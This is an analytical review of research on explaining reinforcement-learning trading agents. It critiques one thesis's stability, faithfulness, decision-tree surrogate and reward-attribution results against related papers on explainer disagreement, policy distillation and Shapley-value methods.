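According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly run this kind of test on the agent itself and check whether its performance falls. For a trading agent, the change in orders would be a better measure than the change in profits, because an agent with missing information can still profit by luck in a rising market.

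Another reason the experiment can't settle whether stable explainers are faithful is that Portelli reports stability for four explainers but gives faithfulness figures for only one. The table has one set of masking results per agent, apparently for SHAP's ranking. Portelli writes that saliency did less well in the masking tests, but he gives no figures for it.

The agents can be compared only for SHAP. Its explanations were most stable for DDPG, with an RIS of 1.025, but the gap between AIM and AUM for that agent was only 0.017. PPO had a slightly worse RIS of 1.059 but by far the clearest masking result. These results do not suggest a pattern, and four agents are too few to establish one.

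### Changes between market regimes

An explanation that stays the same after a tiny change in prices may still change completely when the market regime changes. Portelli lists the five most important features for each agent in each regime. An agent's bullish and sideways lists have no features in common for A2C, DDPG and TD3, and one for PPO, the relative strength index of American Express.

These differences could mean that the agents use different signals in flat markets, or they could come from near-ties in salience. The ten most salient features are only about 2.5 times as salient as the average feature, so small differences in the data might put five different features at the top. Repeating the ranking on random halves of the bullish days would help separate the two possibilities. If the two halves' lists differed just as much, the market regime would not be the reason.

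Portelli also writes that RIS rises modestly around changes of regime, but he reports only medians for the whole period. He chose the size of the disturbances separately for each regime, which makes RIS harder to compare between regimes. RIS measures the worst case among nearby states, so larger disturbances can raise it.

The bearish results rest on very little data. If each decision record covers one agent, one company and one day, the 120 bearish records cover a single day of trading by four agents in thirty companies. The total of 30,276 records is roughly consistent with this, since 251 days would give 30,120. The 48 bearish decisions in Portelli's experiment with language models may therefore all come from the same day. He calls the bearish rankings indicative, which is too strong if the bearish regime lasted only one day.

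### Disagreement outside trading

Conflicts between explainers are common in other fields too. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Most used several explainers for the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen explainers disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought that the raw values from different explainers were not comparable.

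Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_1) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_2)|}{k}$$

Feature agreement would be 0.25 for two top-twenty lists that share only five features, however high their τ was. Reporting it next to τ would have fixed the main weakness in Portelli's comparison. Three stricter measures also check the features' order, sign or both. The remaining two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, which can be all of them.

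Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, and found that saliency and Integrated Gradients consistently disagreed strongly. We can see a possible reason in the weighted-sum agent, where saliency ranks inputs by their weights and Integrated Gradients ranks them by weight times input. A heavily weighted indicator that happens to be near zero today will therefore rank high with saliency and low with Integrated Gradients.

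Disagreement was worse for loan applications, which had 20 features, than for the data on defendants, which had seven, and it was worst for news articles. But the number of features cannot be the whole explanation, because SHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed closely over all of the features in Portelli's experiment. The hundreds of inputs that trading agents have therefore don't necessarily mean that explanations of them will disagree.

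In an online study, Krishna and colleagues then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite explainer, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers a training objective for the model. Practitioners would then not have to choose, but explanations that agree can still be wrong.

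### Seventeen explainers and twenty measures

The broadest comparison of faithfulness and stability comes from computer vision. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 explainers on photographs and other images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's shape as a set of points. They used 11 measures of faithfulness, six of stability (which they call robustness) and three of complexity, and published each explainer's rank on every measure.

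The rank correlation between the methods' average ranks for faithfulness and stability is about 0.5 for images, 0.2 for medical scans and −0.7 for point clouds. LIME is near the bottom on both for images, but for point clouds it has the best average rank for faithfulness and the worst for stability. A developer who assumed LIME was unfaithful because it was unstable would have been right for images but wrong for point clouds.

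An explanation method can also be both faithful and stable. Klein and colleagues found that GradientSHAP, which they call Expected Gradients, was consistently among the best methods for both. Their table is a little less favourable. GradientSHAP did well on both for images and medical scans, but its average rank for faithfulness on point clouds was 8.0 out of 14.

The averages hide large disagreements between stability measures. For images, Integrated Gradients ranks first on the Lipschitz factor and max-sensitivity but 11th on RIS, so a researcher could call it the most stable explainer or a below-average one, depending on the measure. The rankings may differ partly because RIS divides by each attribution and the other two measures do not.

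Saliency ranks above Integrated Gradients on RIS for all three kinds of data, so its lead in Portelli's experiment is not unique to trading. A good RIS did not make it especially faithful, however. For images, it ranks third on RIS but has an average rank of only about 11th out of 17 for faithfulness.

Klein and colleagues also checked whether measures of the same quality agreed more than random rankings would. For images, the measures clearly did so in only about 27 per cent of cases for four of the explainers, including DeepLIFT, on which DeepSHAP builds. The researchers recommend using many measures and reporting the spread of the ranks as well as their average. Portelli could do this for his four explainers, but his masking test and RIS provide only one comparison for each quality.

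### Newer benchmarks

XRL-Bench has not become a general standard. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists the lack of standardised benchmarks as a limitation of the field, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that XRL-Bench covers only feature importance. XRL-Bench could not evaluate a decision tree or a written explanation, for example.

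The closest successor for stability is ERI-Bench, from *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026). It measures how far attributions drift under small disturbances to the inputs, redundant features, different stages of a model's training, and shifts in the data over time. All four matter in trading. An analyst could add a near-copy of the relative strength index to see how the explainer redistributes the credit, or compare explanations before and after the agent's latest retraining. Portelli saved his agents at several stages of training and examined those versions for stability, but left the results out of his tables. ERI-Bench would not replace a test of faithfulness, because an explanation that never changes would show no drift even if it were unfaithful.

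*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) deals with written explanations that sound right because they repeat general knowledge. Its benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses an open-world game in which knowing the game is not enough to answer questions about a particular agent. A trading version could include an agent that buys when the relative strength index is high, contrary to textbook advice. An explanation that attributed its purchases to a low reading would sound sensible but be wrong. The same language model, Qwen3-32B, writes and evaluates the explanations, so it may miss its own mistakes.

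*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would score explainers by how much they help repair faulty agents. A language model that can write code would receive a faulty agent and an explainer, use the explainer to look for the fault, and try to repair the agent. It could return to the explainer to test new ideas. The rewards earned by the repaired agents would determine the explainer's score. This would give each explainer a single number without anyone having to decide how to weigh stability against faithfulness. The paper does not yet have results.

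Xiong and colleagues describe a case that suggests the idea could work. A computer-controlled fighter in the game Naraka: Bladepoint kept repeating an ordinary attack when it should have moved on to a special one. TabularSHAP attributed this mainly to an input that marked the special attack as unavailable. The engineers traced that input to a programming error that, after an attack, stopped the game from registering the fighter as standing on the ground. Once they corrected the error, the fighter learned the right sequence.

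The repair is good evidence that the explanation was faithful on this point, and nobody had to calculate AIM or RIS to show this. But it is one success, chosen by the explainer's developers. EvalXRL would also count the failures. It would still be little help in judging explanations of agents that work properly, because those agents have no fault to find. A bank would need other tests for the explanations its traders read on ordinary days.

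## Whether a readable set of rules can stand in for the policy

Policy transparency is the criterion of whether a person can read a description of the policy and predict what the agent would do in a new state. A feature attribution doesn't let a trader do this, however faithful and stable it is. When both signals of the toy policy are at 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If the trend signal is then at 0.2 and the dip signal at 0.3, the agent will place an order of 0.8, which a trader can work out mentally from the rule, min(1, x₁ + 2x₂), but not from the two Shapley values.

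A neural network does not come with readable rules, so researchers fit a surrogate to it. Portelli's third layer uses a small decision tree as the surrogate.

### Fitting a tree to an agent

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers run the trained agent and record each state with the action it took.
2. If the actions are continuous, they may turn them into a few labels, such as Buy, Hold and Sell.
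3. An algorithm splits the records in two by comparing one feature with a threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the labels on each side most alike. A common yardstick is the Gini impurity, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of label $k$. A group that is half Buy and half Sell has an impurity of 0.5, and a group that is all Buy has 0.
4. The algorithm splits each group again until the tree reaches a set depth. Each final group, called a leaf, predicts its most common label.
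5. The researchers count the leaves and measure surrogate fidelity, ideally on states that they kept out of the fitting.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses 100,000 recorded decisions for each agent and measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out ones. Portelli reports results for 251 trading days per agent. The last two columns below compare each tree with a rule that always predicts the agent's most common label.

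| Agent | Depth | Leaves | Fidelity | Share of the most common label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 4 | 14 | 0.486 | 0.339 (Buy) | 0.147 |
| PPO | 4 | 12 | 0.562 | 0.355 (Buy) | 0.207 |
| DDPG | 4 | 13 | 0.582 | 0.347 (Sell) | 0.235 |
| TD3 | 5 | 15 | 0.570 | 0.454 (Sell) | 0.116 |

TD3's tree has the second-highest fidelity but the smallest gain. It gets 143 days right, compared with 114 for always predicting Sell. *ReShap* (2026), which fits surrogates to game-playing agents, has a more extreme case. The A2C agents for two games each repeated a single action throughout the recorded play, so a tree with a single leaf would have imitated them perfectly.

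Portelli argues that a fidelity of 0.5 to 0.6 is respectable for such small trees in a noisy market. That depends on whether he tested the trees on days that weren't used to build them, which looks doubtful. He reports the shares of Buy, Hold and Sell for both the records used to build the trees and the evaluation window, and all twelve numbers match.

A tree can do fairly well by luck on the data used to fit it. If the labels were random, with a third of each kind, and someone sorted the 251 days into 14 groups without looking at the labels, predicting the most common label in each group would still be right on about 45 per cent of days. A tree's groups are fitted to the labels, so it would do better. If Portelli did score the tree on the days used to fit it, A2C's 0.486 could be due to chance alone.

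### Two figures to check

Portelli probably miscounted the nodes in his trees. A binary tree has one more leaf than it has splits, so the A2C tree, with 14 leaves, should have 13 splits and 27 nodes in total, but he reports 40. He also reports at least 34 nodes for each of his three trees of depth 4, which can have at most 31. Counting the splits twice would give all four of his totals (27 + 13 = 40 for A2C), so his leaf counts may well be right.

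The other, more important discrepancy is that A2C's tree has a fidelity of 0.684 on bullish days and 0.517 on sideways days, but only 0.486 overall. The figures by regime cover 240 of the 251 days. Even if the tree was wrong on all the other 11, its overall fidelity would be at least 0.494. If about two-thirds of the days were bullish, as in Portelli's decision records, overall fidelity would be at least 0.60, and A2C's tree would rank first instead of last. DDPG's overall figure is also below both of its regime figures, which is possible only if nearly nine in ten days were bullish.

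Portelli concludes that the trees imitate A2C and PPO better in bullish periods, and DDPG and TD3 better in sideways ones. But in his table, the TD3 tree has higher fidelity on bullish days (0.600) than on sideways days (0.559).

### Thirty orders become one label

Even a perfect tree would leave out most of what these agents do, because averaging the thirty daily orders into one label hides their size and which companies the agent prefers. An average purchase of 51 shares and one of 100 shares both count as Buy, while one of 49 shares counts as Hold.

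Portelli takes the labels from the orders the agent requests, so a Buy label doesn't show that the agent bought anything. At $150 a share, 50 shares in each of thirty companies would cost $225,000. An agent with $1 million in cash could make that purchase four times, but it could keep requesting it after the cash ran short.

A2C's labels are also suspiciously even, with 85 Buy, 83 Hold and 83 Sell. If the thirty orders were unrelated, they would mostly cancel out, and their average would almost never pass 50 shares in either direction. The agent may tend to buy or sell nearly everything at once. Or Portelli may have set the cut-offs to give three groups of similar size. "Buy" would then mean only that the agent bought more than on its other days. TD3's uneven labels count against the second explanation, but the thesis's rounding rule does not make the first one likely either.

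A surrogate can also predict numbers directly. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) distils a TD3 agent into formulas for the hedge ratio, the amount of an asset to hold against an option on it. But that agent sets one number at a time, and Lek (2023) warns in *Towards Interpretable High-Dimensional Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that readable rules become impractical when an agent must handle many dimensions.

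Even one continuous action is hard for a tree to reproduce, because each leaf can output only one value. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a TD3 agent held a pole almost still with small, smooth corrections. The tree that imitated it jumped between fixed levels of force, and the pole swung back and forth. In trading, such jumps add fees. A surrogate that needlessly traded a quarter of the portfolio every day would lose about 6 per cent of its value a year at Portelli's fee of 0.1 per cent.

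### Why a close imitation can still trade badly

Fidelity measures agreement in the states the agent reached. When a surrogate trades by itself, its mistakes change its cash and holdings, and it soon faces states the agent never visited. It was not trained on those states, so it is likely to make more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how these errors compound and proposes a remedy called DAgger. Researchers repeatedly let the imitator act, have the expert label each state the imitator reached with the action the expert would have taken, add these examples to the data, and fit the imitator again.

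DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed that with an algorithm called VIPER, which chooses training states in proportion to how much is at stake in them:

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected future reward in state $s$ if the agent follows its own policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward if it takes action $a$ first. Suppose the worst action would cost 10 dollars on a quiet day and 50,000 dollars on the eve of a crash. VIPER would sample the eve of the crash 5,000 times as often, so the tree's few splits would go toward getting that day right. In the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger's needed 7,967.

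Bastani and colleagues also prove that an imitator that agrees with the best policy more often can earn less. In one version of their example, an agent makes ten moves in a corridor. The best policy moves left, turns down just before the end and wins 30 points. A policy that always moves left agrees with it on nine of the ten moves, but misses the turn and wins nothing. A policy that always moves right agrees on only one move, but wins between 29 and 30 points at the other end.

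This also happens with trained agents. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a logistic regression that matched 82.9 per cent of an agent's actions in Ms. Pacman played badly. A tree that matched only 54.7 per cent of another agent's actions in RoadRunner scored slightly higher than the agent. Portelli's trees have about the same fidelity as the RoadRunner tree, so they might trade well or badly. He could not have tested this by running them, because their "Buy" output does not specify which shares to buy.

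The relevant result depends on how the surrogate will be used. A risk manager who wants to predict the agent's actions needs high fidelity, so the RoadRunner tree would be useless to them despite its score. A bank that wants to replace the agent can ignore fidelity if the surrogate trades well.

### A trading agent reduced to one rule

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, aim for both. Their agent trades a single asset using the order book, the list of purchases and sales that other traders have offered to make. At each step it bets on a rise, bets on a fall or stays out. The surrogate is a linear policy, which turns weighted sums of the features into probabilities for the three actions. In essence, the training maximises

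$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] - \eta \sum_{s,a}\big(\pi_{\text{linear}}(a\mid s) - \pi_{\text{agent}}(a\mid s)\big)^2$$

The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the agent's estimate of how much better an action is than its usual behaviour. The second term penalises departures from the agent's choices, and $\eta$ sets its weight. The linear policy loses little by choosing differently from the agent when buying and selling look equally good, but it loses a lot if it misses the moments when the agent makes most of its profit.

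One of their tests shows why ordinary fidelity can be too strict. They gave a pole-balancing agent 100 numbered actions, designed so that several push with almost the same force. If a surrogate picks a different number from the agent, ordinary fidelity counts it as wrong, even when the pole moves in the same way.

VIPER has to query the agent throughout training, while this method works from a fixed record. But the record must include the agent's estimated value for every possible action, so a plain log of trades would not be enough.

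The trading agent's weights reduced to a one-line rule: buy if the quantity wanted at the best buying price exceeds the quantity offered at the best selling price, and otherwise sell. Most features had been rated as important in a feature-importance ranking for the same agent, so nobody could have inferred the rule from that ranking.

The evidence that the linear rule keeps the agent's profit is weaker. Dispoto and colleagues compare the rule with the agent in a chart over six random seeds and call the result satisfactory, but they don't state what share of the profit the rule keeps. The simulation had no transaction costs, and the balance between buyers and sellers can reverse from one moment to the next, so fees on frequent trades might wipe out the gains. The agent was also easy to simplify. Because trading was free, it needed to learn only about the next price change, whereas Portelli's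 agents had to weigh rewards months away.

### How small the rules can be

Larger trees usually perform better, up to a certain size. In Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 31 nodes to draw with the opponent, one with 127 to win by 20 points, and one with 769, about six times as many, to win by the maximum of 21. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes the same compromise for another type of tree, which came closer to the agent's performance but became harder to interpret as it grew deeper.

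In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) started with large trees and cut them back. The table shows some of their results for a spacecraft-landing task. The scores are the rewards each tree earned by itself, not its agreement with the original network.

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
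| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

A tree with 32 leaves earned a higher average reward than one with 126, but removing one leaf from the smaller tree lowered its average by over 14 percentage points. Rewards varied widely around these averages, so these differences are probably partly luck. Anyone who picks a small tree because it scored best should test it again on new data.

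Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each branch, removes the least-visited ones and reruns the policy to check that the reward has not dropped too far. This could fail badly in trading. A branch for market crashes would get almost no visits in a year like Portelli's test year, and removing it would not lower the reward until the next crash.

Even 32 leaves may be too many for a person to keep in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody could work through the whole policy in one of VIPER's large trees, although anyone can trace the rules behind a single decision. Ringer and Tokic admit that the number of leaves is an untested measure of readability, since a larger tree with familiar features may be easier to follow. ReShap includes a more direct test, in which participants received a tree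 and four questions, each with values for three features, and the researchers recorded their answers, response times and trust ratings.

A tree that is too large to read can still be useful, because software can check it. When Bastani and colleagues examined a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, their software found a starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. They added one node and proved that the tree never loses. A bank could use the same method to check that a tree never buys when turbulence is above a limit. The proof would cover only the tree, so it would not rule out such purchases if the original network were still placing the orders.

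### Measures for logical rules

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tree with logical rules and proposes measures that do not depend on users' opinions. Its software searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for an agent's recorded decisions. One such rule has a warehouse robot move forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

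Their closest equivalent to fidelity is the activation rate, which they calculate for each action $a$:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ and the rules implied } a}{\text{times the agent took } a}$$

For the warehouse robots, the overall rate rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent. The rules captured loading a shelf much better than moving around, probably because a robot can reach the same place by several routes. An overall fidelity figure alone would have hidden this difference. For a trading agent, separate rates could show that the rules explain its sales well but not its purchases.

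The activation rate has a serious gap, though, because it ignores the times when the rules imply an action that the agent did not take. A set of rules that implied Buy, Hold and Sell every day would score 100 per cent without predicting anything. Portelli's plain fidelity avoids this problem because his trees must choose one label.

Another measure, feature coverage, is the share of the conditions in the rules that mention a given feature. The remaining two compare sets of rules, using one minus the overlap:

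$$d(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

For syntactic distance, $X$ and $Y$ are the conditions that two sets of rules attach to an action. For semantic distance, they are the actions that the two sets imply in the same state. "Buy if the relative strength index is below 30" and "buy if it is below 31" have the maximum syntactic distance of 1, but their semantic distance is almost always 0.

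Semantic distance could supply the stability test that Portelli's trees lack. It could also reveal changes that don't show up in profits. In the experiments of Veronese and colleagues, the rules kept changing after the agents' rewards had levelled off, so a bank that retrained an agent might get the same return from a different strategy.

These measures depend partly on human judgment, because someone has to choose the vocabulary of the rules, such as "shelf to the north". A poor choice would lower the activation rate even if the agent behaved very simply. The measures also do not show whether anyone can use the rules.

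### Interpretable from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions should not depend on surrogates. A surrogate that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and any other surrogate gives some wrong explanations that the reader can't tell from the right ones. Rudin considers a surrogate that is right 90 per cent of the time too unreliable to trust, and Portelli's trees are right on 49 to 58 per cent of days.

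A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that used race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. But COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Portelli's tree for PPO could mislead in the same way. Turbulence accounts for 60 per cent of the tree's feature importance, but the network might be responding to prices that move with turbulence.

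An agent with an interpretable policy trades by the same rules that people read, so there is no surrogate fidelity to measure. Rudin rejects the standard objection that simple models perform worse, calling it a myth for structured data with meaningful features, and cites a model with three rules that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Trading indicators are data of this kind. But Rudin's examples are predictions that researchers can check against known outcomes, while a trading agent has to learn from delayed rewards.

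The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Ringer and Tokic's trees of up to 1,024 leaves kept 56 per cent of the network's reward for a simulated running robot and 46 per cent for a walking one. In one version of the landing task, however, the tree received a reward of 233, compared with 149 for the network. Bastani and colleagues kept 96 per cent of the reward for the running robot, but their tree was almost five times as large and imitated a weaker network.

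Their experiment with Cart Pole suggests that simple policies may be hard to train even when they can perform well. A tree trained directly scored 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while a three-node tree extracted from a trained network scored the full 200. A bank could therefore train a network, distil it into a tree and trade with the tree. This would meet Rudin's demand if the tree traded well enough and people could read it.

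A readable tree may be too small for an agent that places thirty continuous orders a day. Lek tries a compromise for an agent that manages clients' savings. Lek builds on designs in which an agent follows a default policy and learns when to depart from it, and adds a structure that keeps the agent's actions consistent over time. Lek concludes that structure and simplicity can make such agents easier to interpret without sacrificing performance. But the agent still contains neural networks, which Lek explains with Shapley values.

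## Whether explanations account for profit and loss

A decision tree can describe exactly when an agent buys without showing whether those purchases are profitable. In finance, unlike in most fields, researchers can compare an explanation with the money the agent made or lost, as well as with the model it describes. A risk manager who learns that an agent trades on the relative strength index will then want to know whether doing so makes money.

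Researchers use the name "reward attribution" for three methods that answer different questions.

| Method | What it divides up | Among what |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | The future reward that the agent expects | Parts of the reward, such as returns, costs and risk |
| Shapley values for expected return | The future reward that the policy earns on average | The features that the agent observes |
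| Regression on realised returns | The returns of a test period | The attributions from the same period |

### Splitting the reward into parts

Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use the fact that a reward is often a sum. If the reward is the return minus trading costs minus a penalty for risk, the agent can learn a separate value for each part:

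$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{return}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{cost}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$$

Each term is the expected discounted total of one part of the reward after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. All three must be calculated over the same later trades. If the cost term were calculated as if the agent would stop trading tomorrow, and the return term as if it would carry on, the terms would not add up to the value that the agent acts on.

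Suppose an agent can buy 100 Boeing shares or keep its portfolio as it is, and expects the following values in dollars.

| | Return | Cost | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 900 | −60 | −500 | 340 |
| Keep | 400 | 0 | −150 | 250 |
| Difference | 500 | −60 | −350 | 90 |

The agent buys because it expects 500 dollars more in returns, which outweighs the extra cost and risk. A trader can dispute this explanation without knowing anything about neural networks. If the trader thinks the risk penalty should be 30 per cent higher, the risk difference becomes −455 and the agent should keep its portfolio.

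Splitting the reward can also expose mistakes in the reward itself, such as one in Portelli's adjustment for volatility, which divides the training reward by a number slightly above 1. The risk part is the amount the division adds or takes away. On days when the agent makes money, the division lowers the reward slightly, as a penalty should, but on days when it loses money, the division shrinks the loss and so raises the reward. The effect is tiny, but a separate column for risk would show that it has the wrong sign on losing days.

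The method does not link rewards to features, so the trader in the example would not learn which indicators led the agent to expect 900 dollars. The values are also only the agent's estimates. A bank could check the cost estimates by adding up the fees the agent later paid, but the return estimates are harder to check because returns vary so much.

### Attributing expected return to features

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour from its outcomes. Its example is a self-driving car guided by road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. The car follows the arrow, or picks a road at random if it cannot see one. It loses 1 point for every turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, both roads lead to the destination and are equally long. At the second,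 a wrong turn takes the car off the map.

| | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's contribution to the probability of the chosen turn | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected return with the arrow | 8 | 9 |
| Expected return without the arrow | 8 | 4 |
| Arrow's contribution to expected return | 0 | 5 |

The arrow determines the turn at both junctions, but it affects the outcome only at the second. Similarly, an indicator could determine which of two shares an agent buys without affecting the agent's profit, if both shares do equally well.

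The contributions to expected return are Shapley values. Calculating them requires the expected return when the agent knows only some features. Beechey and his co-authors assume that the agent lacks the other features only in the state under study and sees all features in every other state. The contributions add up to the expected return with all features minus the expected return with none. A negative total would mean that the agent would do better by ignoring its inputs in that state.

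Under the toy policy, min(1, x₁ + 2x₂), the attributions for expected profit can change while the attributions for the order stay the same. When both signals are at 0.2, the order is 0.6, of which the trend signal contributes 0.2 and the dip signal 0.4. If a full order would earn 1,000 dollars on average that day, the signals contribute 200 and 400 dollars to expected profit. If a full order would lose 1,000 dollars on average, they contribute −200 and −400 dollars.

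Beechey and colleagues also explain predictions separately. The distance on a road sign helps an observer predict how many points the car will collect, even though the car ignores it. They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes. The SHAP values that Kumar and colleagues calculated for a deep Q-network, for example, explain a predicted reward. If turbulence contributes heavily to such a prediction, the network may be predicting poor returns in turbulent markets whatever the agent does.

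To work out how an agent would act with features missing, Beechey and colleagues average its behaviour over the states it visits that match the known features:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s_C) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Here $s_C$ is the set of known feature values and $p(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in state $s'$ when it observes them. This rule can give credit to a feature that the agent never uses. In the driving example, the distance alone identifies the junction, so the rule gives the arrow and the distance equal credit for the turn. Trading indicators overlap in the same way. Drawing the missing values independently of the known ones instead gives unused features no credit, but it creates impossible states, such as a very high relative strength index after a month of falling prices. The researchers prefer to average over real states because an agent's response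 to an impossible one is hard to interpret.

Expected return is also harder to measure in a market than in a game, which researchers can replay thousands of times from the same position. A backtest helps a little, because recorded prices do not react to the agent's orders. A researcher could hide the relative strength index from the agent for one day, let it keep trading until the end of the year, and compare the final portfolio with the one from the original run. But this gives a single outcome rather than an average, and it depends on how prices happened to move after that day.

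### Comparing an agent with hindsight

Guan and Liu compared the signals that an agent gave weight to with the signals that would have been profitable. Their test covered 295 trading days from July 2020 to the start of September 2021 and used four indicators for the thirty Dow stocks. They followed four steps for each day.

1. They found the best portfolio that someone who already knew the day's returns could have chosen.
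2. They fitted a linear model that related each stock's part in that portfolio to its indicators, which gave a reference weight for each indicator.
3. They applied Integrated Gradients to the agent's expected future reward, which gave the agent's own weight for each indicator.
4. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of weights.

They then averaged the daily correlations and, because the agents plan ahead, repeated the comparison with reference weights averaged over 20 days. The other four models in the table predict the next day's returns, and a separate calculation turns the predictions into a portfolio.

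| Model | Correlation, one day | Correlation, 20 days | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.024 | 0.090 | 2.11 |
| A2C | 0.030 | 0.078 | 2.04 |
| Support vector machine | 0.034 | −0.006 | 1.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.055 | −0.030 | 0.59 |
| Decision tree | 0.068 | −0.030 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.052 | −0.015 | 0.36 |

Guan and Liu conclude that the agents trade better because they are better at predicting several days ahead. The pattern fits this conclusion, but the correlations are very small, and even PPO's is only 0.09.

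The statistical support is also weaker than it looks, because neighbouring 20-day averages share 19 of their 20 days and the paper mentions no correction for this. PPO's 20-day correlation has a z-statistic (the average divided by its standard error) of 2.16, which passes a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. A2C's is 1.58, which passes only at 10 per cent. The test period holds only 14 non-overlapping 20-day windows. If those were the only independent observations, PPO's z-statistic would fall to about 0.5. The true figure probably lies between 0.5 and 2.16, since the agent's weights also change from day to day.

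The reference weights are probably noisy too. If the hindsight portfolio uses the same low risk aversion as the paper's other portfolios, almost all the money goes into the day's best share. For a share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, a lead of about 0.04 percentage points over the second-best share would be enough. The reference weights would then mostly reflect the indicators of one company that happened to do best that day.

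The Sharpe ratios may have another explanation. The Dow itself had a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over the period, so most of the agents' success came from holding shares in a rising market. Linear regression, the decision tree and the random forest had annual volatilities above 40 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for the agents. This suggests that these three models held large positions in a few shares, which would lower their Sharpe ratios even if they predicted returns equally well. None of the figures include trading costs, because the paper's formula for portfolio value leaves them out.

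### Regressing returns on attributions

Portelli's fourth layer compares attributions with realized returns by regressing 60-day average rewards on the attributions. The windows overlap, and he fits the regression by ordinary least squares. He concludes that a few groups of indicators account for most of the variation in rewards.

R², the share of the variation in returns that the regression reproduces, would be the natural evidence for this. He lists it among his measures but does not report it in the layer 4 results. Even a very high R² would mean little, because the test year is too short for a regression with 180 predictors (six indicators for each of thirty stocks). The table shows how many 60-day windows fit into the 251-day test year, and the R² to expect if the attributions were unrelated to returns and the windows were independent.

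| Days between the starts of windows | Number of windows | R² from 180 unrelated predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | about 0.94 |
| 2 | 96 | 1 |
| 60 (no overlap) | 4 | 1 |

With fewer windows than predictors, the regression can fit any series of returns perfectly. Even with 192 windows, it has almost enough predictors to do so. The windows are also not independent, since each shares 59 of its 60 days with the next. This overlap makes a good fit even easier to get, because slowly changing attributions can match slowly changing returns by chance.

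Combining the indicators into Portelli's three families (momentum, direction of trend and volatility bands) before the regression would help, but four separate windows would still be too few, because three weights and a constant can fit them exactly. Even a single predictor would need a correlation of about 0.95 over four windows to pass the usual test of significance. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations per predictor, which means 30 separate windows, or about seven years of trading, for three families and about 430 years for 180 indicators.

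He emphasises agreement between explanation methods rather than R², reporting values of 0.86 to 0.92 for the feature weights from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. But the weights could be just as similar even if none of the methods explained the returns.

A placebo test would settle this. A researcher could shift the returns by several months, to pair each window's attributions with returns from another part of the year, and rerun the regressions. If the explainers still agreed at around 0.9, their agreement would not be evidence about returns. The test would also show whether the R² from the correct dates was any higher than the R² from mismatched dates.

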